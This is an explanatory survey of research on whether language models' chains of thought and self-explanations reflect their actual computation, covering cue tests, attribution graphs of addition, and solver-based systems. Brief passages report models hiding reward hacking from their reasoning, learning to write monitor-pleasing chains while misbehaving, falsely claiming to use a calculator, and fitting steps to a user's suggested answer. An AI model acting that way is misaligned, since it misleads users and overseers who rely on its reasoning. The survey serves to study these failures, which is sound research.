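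Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving things out doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. In their cue test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed because they didn't mention the hint. When they replaced these failed chains with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also adjusted the models' weights to make them unlearn individual steps of the failed chains. For Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where they could apply this test.

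So a good share of the chains that omitted the hint still affected the answer, as in the example where the professor's opinion led to a slanted argument and the argument led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's analysis of causal effects supports this reading, because part of the hint's influence passed through chains that never mentioned it. This is a good response to the cue tests if the question is whether the text played a role. But the text is still a poor guide to why the answer was C, because it leaves out the main reason, the professor's opinion.

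Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether many chains omit the hint only for lack of space. They generated up to 128 chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a random selection would mention the hint. Suppose 10 chains all end in the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the hint. Of the 210 ways to choose 4 chains, 70 include neither of those 2, so the chance is 1 − 70/210, or two-thirds. With the professor hint and selections of 16 chains, the chance was close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, larger selections made little difference.

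This evidence is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. If each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, a sample of 16 would include at least one mention 81% of the time. A reader normally sees only one chain, so a mention of the professor in a different chain doesn't help them. Chen and colleagues also found that the chains with omissions were the longer ones, which is evidence against lack of space as the main cause, at least for the models they tested.

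Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger case when they warn against treating the mention rate as a target. Developers can train models to mention hints, and Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. A model trained this way might reliably mention planted hints and still omit whatever influences its answers in everyday use.

#### When the task is too hard without text

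METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked what a reader can still learn from text that scores badly on cue tests. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the chain that the model was using the clue. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that chains are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

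Suppose a question comes with the clue "The answer is C". A model can follow this clue without writing anything about it, because it takes no working out. Now suppose the clue is that the position of the right option equals the remainder when 17 × 23 × 31 is divided by 4. A model that can't calculate this without writing out the steps has to write down 391, then 12,121, then the remainder, 1. Anyone who reads the chain can see the model using the clue to choose option A. Lanham and colleagues' results on addition problems are consistent with this, since models depended more on their written reasoning when there were more numbers to add.

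This largely reconciles METR's view with that of Barez and colleagues. The low rates come mostly from hints that a model can follow without reasoning about them, and they give little reason to expect that a model could carry out a long calculation without showing any sign of it in its chain of thought. When a model can make a decision in one step, such as whether to trust a professor or lean towards no, the chain may well leave out the cause. Many important judgements are of this kind, such as whether an applicant seems suitable or a scan looks abnormal.

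The argument from difficulty also depends on what a particular model can do without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, fewer tasks require them to write it out. Training can also weaken the link between the chain of thought and the answer. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for chains that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such chains while still misbehaving. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that this model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor.

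## How language models do arithmetic and how they say they do it

Planting cues and editing chains of thought can show that something influenced a model's answer, but not how the model computed the answer. For simple addition, researchers have partly mapped that computation. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so they can run a model on every one and record which sums activate each part of it. They can then compare the results with the model's explanation of how it did the sum.

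### Attribution graphs

A language model contains many *neurons*, simple units that each combine their inputs and pass on a number. One neuron is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so a list of active neurons explains little. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the output of the neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. In place of neurons, the second network uses 30 million *features*, only a small fraction of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as Texas or a number ending in 6, by looking at the texts that activate it.

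An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features affected one another and the answer on a single question. The researchers remove the features and connections that made little difference, then group similar features by hand. For the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Some connections also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

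The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as pausing the balancing program and replacing its 9 with a 12.

### 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

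- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
- The other path fixes the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".

Together, the two paths favour 95, which is 3 away from 92. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away.

Both paths rely on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as the one for 6 and 9. The model needs these before it can have a feature for the last digit of the sum, because a feature becomes active when a weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold. A single feature could not recognise sums of 5 directly, for example, because it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The first two problems contain the same digits in the same positions as the last two, so the weighted totals for each pair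 of problems add up to the same number. If both of the first pair pass the threshold, at least one of the second pair must too.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths separately. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit path largely unaffected. The new answers don't always make obvious sense. The 8 in 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when adding 6 to 6 would suggest an answer ending in 2.

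The model also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the publication year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The carrying explanation

The researchers also asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. When they traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

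The explanation is valid, because each step is correct and the method works for any two whole numbers. It is also plausible, since most readers learned the method at school. But it isn't faithful, although the first step is partly right because the last digit did depend on the 6 and the 9. Nothing in the graph as the researchers describe it corresponds to a carried 1, and the 9 in the tens place came from an estimate of the whole sum, not from adding 3, 5 and 1. The model also wrote the steps after giving its answer, so the answer can't have depended on them.

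The explanation is a reconstruction, much like Wolfram|Alpha's separately produced steps, except that the same model wrote both the answer and the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights made its answers more accurate. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the method the model uses to add.

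The model said it had carried, and someone who believed it would expect it to be as reliable as the school method on longer numbers. The question could also be read as a request for a method, in which case carrying would be a good answer.

### A clock or a bag of rules

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the computation differently. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model's representation of a number resembles a helix, with one part that grows steadily with the number and others that go round in circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

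The models then add numbers much as one adds turns of a clock hand. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. That circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The last digit is easier to read on the circle of 10, where they are 36 degrees apart.

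To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote the model's internal state for that number with the helix for the original one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Restoring the model's actual state raised it by 8.34, while using a fitted polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what matters for addition. For multiplying by 1.5, a general statistical summary of the model's state worked better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

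*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, had earlier concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. In their example, 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the sum of many small contributions gives 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic correctly. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell on problems the rule covered.

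In all three accounts, the model combines several partial results into an answer, and none of the accounts includes carrying. In the two studies of open models, the model also produces the whole answer as a single token, so it never writes a separate last digit to carry from.

The three studies disagree about how orderly the process is. Kantamneni and Tegmark find one algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues find an unordered collection of rules. Lindsey and colleagues' graph falls in between, with many partial rules arranged in successive stages. The choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement, because the first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Part of it probably comes from describing the process at different levels of detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark can describe the activity of individual neurons in terms of helices, so a neuron that looks like a separate rule for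 one kind of answer may also be part of the clock algorithm.

### Near misses in a newer model

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a more recent model, Qwen3-4B, on the harder task of adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it reaches the columns that produce it.

Wen and colleagues give the example 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the ones to 11. Dividing the tens total by 10 and the ones total by 100, then adding the results, gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The whole-number part, 1, is the carry into the hundreds column, so the first digit of the answer is 6. The researchers call the 1.51 the *carry potential*, and found that the model's internal states are arranged smoothly according to this quantity.

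They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some error and then in effect rounds it down. An error of 0.05 doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.98 it can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. This fits the model's mistakes, which are mostly off by one and cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. A person carrying on paper can recognise 98 as less than 100 as easily as 51. Someone who took the carrying explanation literally would therefore not know which sums to double-check.

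### Real, invented and backwards calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also examined cases in which the model writes its steps before the answer. In one, it needs the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64, and the written step, 0.8, reflects that calculation.

In another problem the model needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model had guessed. This evidence is weaker, because the graph can miss parts of the model's computation. The researchers note, for instance, that the model might have based its guess on the fact that cosines of random angles are most often close to 1 or −1.

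In the third case, the user asks for the same cosine but says they worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote 0.8, which would lead to 4. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, which gives about 3.8.) In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5.

Two experiments support this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps consistently led to the new suggestion. In the square root problem, by contrast, the model always found that √64 is 8 and gave the correct final answer, despite some second-guessing.

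As with the slanted argument for the professor's option, the final answer may well depend on the written 0.8, although the text doesn't show where that number came from. A cue test could detect the user's influence, but the graph also shows part of how that influence works.

A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compared the backwards calculation to writing a rhyme. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Choosing the ending first works well in verse, but in a calculation it makes a wrong suggestion look independently supported.

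### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even for these, the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Wherever the substitute network fails to match the original, the researchers add an *error node*, which makes up the difference but can't be interpreted. They also copy the model's *attention*, the process that moves information between parts of the text, without explaining it. The cosine graph therefore shows that the model used the user's 4, but not why it attended to that number.

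Such substitutes seem to vary in how closely they match the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites one study in which *transcoders*, the type of network used here, did at least as well as an older method on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and another in which they did worse on Gemma 2 2B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, Lindsey and colleagues' features may be more like Nikankin and colleagues' neurons than they appear.

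The models are also old. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind current systems. Anthropic has released tools that let other researchers use the method (*open source circuit tracing*) and has tried them on two small open models. In 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the method to study planning in Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion weights, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapted it to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images. These papers show that the method works on newer models, but not that those models add 36 and 59 the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

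### Long addition in writing

Carrying can be a faithful explanation if the model writes it out before answering. Suppose it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then "3 + 5 + 1 = 9". The carried 1 is part of the model's input when it adds the tens. If we change that 1 to 0 and the model then writes 8 for the tens and answers 85, the answer depended on the written carry. This dependence should be stronger for longer numbers, as it was for longer lists in Lanham and colleagues' work.

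*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares internal and written carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using sums of up to six digits. Dalton could read the correct carries from the model's internal activity, but this didn't show that the model used them. In 64 pairs of problems, one method of changing an internal carry produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the finished model, and another method never did. Perhaps the model spreads the carry over many places or doesn't rely on one at all.

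The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton prevented the model from looking back at particular passages in its own working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the finished model, blocking passages about carrying changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen ones. Writing out the steps also raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems it completed both with and without them. An earlier version of the model was similarly sensitive to written carries but did not gain comparable accuracy from writing out the steps, much like the model on Lanham and colleagues' logic questions.

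Even a faithful written addition shows only how the model combined the columns, not how it added the digits in each one. The line "6 + 9 = 15" may be a real step in the calculation, but the model still has to produce the 15 internally, perhaps with the kind of table entries that Lindsey and colleagues found.

### Training models to describe their own computation

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, different training might produce better explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer three kinds of question about the original:

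- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- How would the output change if we replaced part of the model's internal state?
- How would the answer change if we removed certain words, such as a hint, from the question?

The researchers got the correct answers for the last two by running the experiments, and for the first they used descriptions from existing tools for interpreting models. They therefore trained for agreement with evidence about the model, which avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to training on human justifications.

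For features held back from training, another language model scored the trained copy's descriptions 76 out of 100 for agreement with the existing ones. The untrained model scored 40, and a method that copied the description of the most similar known feature scored 59. A trained Qwen3-8B scored 70. Li and colleagues take such results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

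That may overstate what the results show. Llama-3-8B, a related but different model, scored 77, slightly more than the copy. A much larger Llama model improved from 64 to 74 when the researchers first aligned its internal representations with the target's. The advantage may therefore come largely from having a similar internal format rather than from anything like self-knowledge. The copy's weights also change during training, so it describes the model as it was before training. When its training answers come from imperfect tools, it can also learn their mistakes.

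The same approach could directly test the carrying explanation. Researchers could ask a trained model what would happen to its answer to 36 + 59 if they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", then run the experiment. Correct predictions across many sums would be much better evidence of how the model adds than a recitation of the school method.

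## Language models trained on solver traces or connected to a solver

A symbolic solver's steps have an exact meaning, and a program can check each one. A language model's text usually has neither advantage, so some researchers have trained models to write traces like a solver's, and others have connected models to a solver that handles part of the problem. A model trained on traces may learn the form of the steps without doing the search they describe. A connected solver does carry out its steps, but they explain only the part of the problem it is given.

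### What an A* trace records

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. Take this small grid:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | free | free | free |
| Row 1 | free | wall | goal |
| Row 0 | start | free | wall |

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell two values, the number of moves from the start and an estimate of the moves left. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each stage, A* moves the open cell with the lowest total to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list.

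From the start, A* can go right to (1, 0) or up to (0, 1), where the first number is the column. Both cells are one move from the start and at least two from the goal, so both have a total of 3. Suppose A* explores (1, 0) first. This cell is a dead end, with walls above it and to its right. A* then explores (0, 1) and continues through (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2) to the goal, which is five moves from the start.

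A version of A* that logs its work prints "create" when it adds a cell to the open list and "close" when it moves one to the closed list. After it has closed the start, the trace for our grid continues:

```
create 1 0 c1 c2
create 0 1 c1 c2
close 1 0 c1 c2
close 0 1 c1 c2
create 0 2 c2 c3
```

Each line gives the cell's column and row, then its two costs, marked with a c. The third line is the dead end, since A* creates no new cells after it. When A* itself prints these lines, they faithfully record its search cell by cell, but leave out the comparisons it used to choose each cell.

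### Models that write A* traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they had never seen ordinary text. Each training example contained a maze, the A* trace and the path that A* found. Given a new maze, a model had to write a trace and then a path. The researchers counted any legal path to the goal as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

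They also wrote a checker that replays a model's trace using its own open and closed lists. If a model wrote "create 1 1" for our grid, the checker would reject the trace because that cell is a wall. It also rejects a trace that closes a cell before putting it on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

A model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those correct paths came with a valid trace. For a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. In a separate experiment, valid traces were less common on longer problems. The training mazes had A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, 87.9% of the model's correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with 51.8% on mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

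The researchers then shuffled the training traces between mazes. A model might see our grid, then the trace of a search through some other maze, then the correct path for our grid. This table shows how often the models found a correct path:

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
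| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, because they had learned to describe the wrong maze. Yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces in nearly every column of the results table. The result for random walls held when the researchers retrained the models from different starting weights and when they shuffled the traces differently.

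The swapped traces clearly helped, since a model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops. Perhaps the extra tokens gave the model more computation, as dots sometimes do. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. As they swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

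Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at 97% to 98%. Trace length also did not reliably reflect a problem's difficulty. On 100 grids with no maze between the start and the goal, the model trained on mazes without loops solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space.

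All this is mainly evidence about validity. An invalid trace shows that the model didn't carry out A* correctly in its text, but not that the path was independent of the text. The error counts include more direct evidence about faithfulness. In about 8% of the responses from the model trained without loops, the trace followed the rules of A*, but the model gave a different path from the one the trace leads to, so the trace doesn't explain the path. Even if writing a swapped trace helped the model find the answer, that trace can't explain the path either, because it describes a search through another maze.

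### Do the results carry over to other models?

The same research group's *Position* (2025) uses the maze results to argue that people should stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. *Beyond Semantics* argues more cautiously that such text can have a meaning people can read but doesn't need one to improve a model's answers.

Results from swapped traces may not apply to ordinary chains of thought. Training on swapped traces teaches a model to ignore their content, because it never helps to predict the path. A model trained on ordinary text has seen many worked solutions in which earlier lines help to predict later ones.

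Valmeekam and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with about 8 billion weights. They trained it further on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A* traces written as English sentences, and describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models. The figures don't support this very well. On another type of maze with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. Correct traces therefore gave a large advantage over paths alone, but swapped traces gave none. On the caves, training on paths alone worked best. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have learned to solve mazes before they trained it.

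Dalton's work with Olmo also suggests that a general-purpose model uses the content of written reasoning. Dalton gave the finished model and an earlier version reasoning that one or the other had written. Both could answer 98% or 99% of the problems without written reasoning, but the reasoning they were given still affected their answers. The earlier version's reasoning ended in a wrong answer more often than the finished model's, and replacing it with the finished model's reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the earlier version and 4 for the finished one.

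#### A follow-up with word problems

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the maze findings on artificial word problems that a program can check step by step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, a model should add the 21 glands and the 18 other organs. The result is 16, because all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If the model adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it still gets 16, but the checker rejects the trace because it uses the wrong quantity.

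The researchers trained small models (124 million weights) on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, the model answered 58.0% of the problems correctly, and 31.6% of those answers came with an invalid trace. About half of the invalid traces had no fault in their form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing them with the problem.

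Swapped traces worked much less well than in the mazes. On problems of the length used in training, a model trained on swapped traces got 81.7% right, while a model trained without any traces got 87.6%. On problems of 20 to 23 operations, both scored between 16% and 19%, little better than the 15% that a model would score by always answering 0. The model trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83%. The success of swapped traces therefore seems to depend on the task. However, a trace did not have to be entirely readable to be useful. Scrambling the tokens in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace did no harm, even on the longest problems.

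The models usually calculated only the quantities they needed, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But every training question had asked about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues kept 20-operation problems the same but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question. So some of what looked like planning was a pattern learned from the training questions.

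Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments don't measure faithfulness and that results from such small models may not apply to the largest ones. Even so, a developer who has found that a model's traces are valid on familiar problems should check them again on harder ones.

### A word problem in three stages

A language model can call a solver instead of imitating one. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the model translate a question into a program and a deterministic solver run it, so that the same program always gives the same result. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems, with an added stage that puts the result into words.

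Suppose three notebooks and a pen cost €11 together, and the pen costs €2. How much does each notebook cost?

1. Translation: the model writes a program that asks SymPy to solve 3x + 2 = 11, where x is the price of a notebook.
2. Solving: SymPy returns 3.
3. Narration: the model replies, "Taking away €2 for the pen leaves €9. Dividing by 3 gives €3 for each notebook."

The answer depends on the program, so if we change the 11 to 14, SymPy returns 4. In this sense the program is faithful by construction, and Lyu and colleagues claim that their method guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. According to the abstract of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the method also outperformed ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

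How much the program shows depends on what the model puts in it. The equation leaves the choice of method to SymPy, which uses a stored formula. The model could instead write a program that calculates 11 − 2 and divides the result by 3, and the computer would then carry out exactly the steps that a reader sees. But the model would already have done the algebra to arrive at those steps, and the program wouldn't show how.

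The narration in our example is a reconstruction that the model wrote after SymPy had returned 3, without any record of how SymPy got there. The same narration would match the second program's calculation, but the model could still describe that calculation wrongly, because the narration has no effect on the answer.

The program also doesn't explain how the model translated the question. If the model misreads the question and assumes that each notebook comes with its own pen, it may write 3(x + 2) = 11. SymPy then correctly returns 5/3, and the wrong answer depends on the program just as the right one did. *Logic-LM* says that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. In the terms used here, a wrong formulation makes the answer wrong but doesn't make the program unfaithful. One clear advantage of the method is that a reader can compare a short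 program with the question much more easily than they can inspect a model's weights.

### How often translations go wrong

Some translation errors are easy to notice. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) examined translations into a formal logic with words such as "all" and "some". The two most common errors were giving a relation the wrong number of terms and putting a symbol where the syntax didn't allow one. A solver can't process such a formula, so the user finds out that something is wrong. These errors still hurt performance, and an ordinary chain of thought was more accurate than the solver-based methods in that study.

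Other errors produce a formula that the solver accepts. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example that states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, then asks whether Harry gains knowledge. If the translation leaves out the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver returns "uncertain", which is correct for the translated problem, although any human reader would say yes. The error types in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) include turning "all" into "some" and swapping the names in a relation, so that "Ann is taller than Ben" becomes "Ben is taller than Ann". A model may also leave out a premise or invent one. *FormalRx* (2026) divides such errors into 28 categories.

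*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often this happens when models translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language with a program that checks proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the paper's own system as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed an automated check of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap to translation errors. They also found that the automated check had rejected some correct translations.

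Letting the system read Lean's error messages improved its translations more than any other tool did. But nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted as a result still failed the check of meaning. Lean can detect a badly formed statement but can't compare a well-formed one with the original English.

Across eight systems, the gap between the two figures ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 points, and newer models seem to make fewer translation errors. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, and a review classified only 4 of those rejections as translation errors. As translations improve, the judge's mistakes may account for more of the measured gap.

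### Programs that already contain the answer

A solver's guarantees apply to an answer only if the solver computes it. In our example, the model might calculate the price of a notebook in its chain of thought and then write a program that just prints 3. The output depends on that program, but the program doesn't show how the price was calculated.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 responses from three reasoning models to problems that involved scheduling meetings, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, 85% of the chains of thought contained attempts to solve the problem, and most of these reached a complete answer.

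Most of the programs then computed the answer again without using the one in the chain of thought. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the chain of thought. Only 47 of these simply printed the answer, and 40 of the 47 came from one model on one set of problems. Another 88 hard-coded some of the model's decisions, and 28 arranged the search to reach the model's answer.

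This matters most when the model has made a mistake. When the chain of thought contained a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed that answer was correct, but 32% of the 84 programs that ran their own search found a correct one. When the chain of thought was right, both kinds of program usually passed, so testing the output didn't show which programs had searched for the answer.

Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced the share of text devoted to solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. For our problem, the question would use names such as "Total1" and "Pen1" in place of €11 and €2, and the program would receive the numbers only when it ran. The model could then write the equation but couldn't work out that the answer was 3. When Amonkar and colleagues tried this with two models on two kinds of scheduling problem, it removed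 97% of the solving without reducing accuracy. The method ensures that the program calculates the answer, but it works only when the values can be separated from the structure of the problem.

### AlphaIntegrator chooses the rules

A model can also work with a solver one step at a time. In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) trained a small model to choose integration rules and built a symbolic engine to apply them. At each step, the model selects a part of the expression, a rule, and any details the rule needs.

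For ∫ x cosh x dx, the model could choose integration by parts, with u = x and dv = cosh x dx. The engine applies the rule and produces x sinh x − ∫ sinh x dx. The model then selects the remaining integral and the rule for sinh x, and the engine returns x sinh x − cosh x. If the model chooses a rule that doesn't apply, the engine leaves the expression unchanged, so a bad choice can't introduce an algebra mistake.

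The model generates up to five candidate steps at a time. The system runs the valid ones through the engine and explores the most probable first, backtracking when it reaches an expression it has seen before. The model has only 10 million weights and learned from 42.5 million steps taken from the solutions of SymPy's `manualintegrate`. On 10,000 new integrals, AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3%, compared with 83.3% for SymPy and 65.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model of the time. It explored an average of 12.9 expressions per solved integral, about half as many as SymPy.

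The printed steps record which rule the engine applied, where, and with what details. They are faithful at that level because each new expression is the input for the next step. Like SAINT's solutions, they leave out the candidates that the system tried and abandoned.

AlphaIntegrator's steps also don't explain why the model chose each rule. SAINT chose its next goal using a readable method for estimating difficulty, and Rubi's conditions show when a rule applies. AlphaIntegrator chose integration by parts because the model gave it a high probability, and the reasons for that are in the weights. A student can check every line of the solution but can't learn from it how to choose a rule for the next integral. Ünsal and colleagues propose reinforcement learning and a larger set of rules as the next improvements, which might help the model solve more integrals but wouldn't make its choices easier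 to explain.

### AlphaGeometry proposes the points

AlphaGeometry (Trinh et al., 2024) inspired AlphaIntegrator, but in AlphaGeometry the symbolic engine finds all the deductions and the language model only suggests additions to the figure.

Suppose that in triangle ABC the sides AB and AC are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first deduces everything it can from the original figure. If it doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes a new point, such as D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that their angles at B and C are equal. The system alternates between deducing and adding points until it reaches the goal (*AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

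The engine may also deduce that AD is perpendicular to BC and bisects the angle at A, two facts the proof doesn't need. A traceback procedure prunes the trace of the engine's work by starting from the goal and keeping only the deductions that lead to it, much as DRAT-trim keeps only the clauses that a refutation needs.

The developers also used traceback to create the training data. They generated random figures, let the engine deduce as many facts as it could, and traced each fact back to a minimal proof. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), this produced roughly 100 million proofs. The developers then trained the model further on the proofs that needed extra points, so it would learn to suggest useful points.

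The finished proof shows that the system added D and how the deductions used it, but not which other points the model proposed first or why it proposed D. In our example, most students could guess the reason, because the midpoint divides the triangle into two matching halves. In an olympiad problem, finding the right extra point can be the hardest part, and a reader may confirm every deduction without seeing how anyone would think of it.

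*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) introduced AlphaGeometry's direct successor, which has a faster engine and a richer language that can describe, for example, moving points. Its developers also trained it on about three times as many synthetic proofs. AlphaGeometry2 performs at gold-medallist level on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it still relies on a language model to suggest points.

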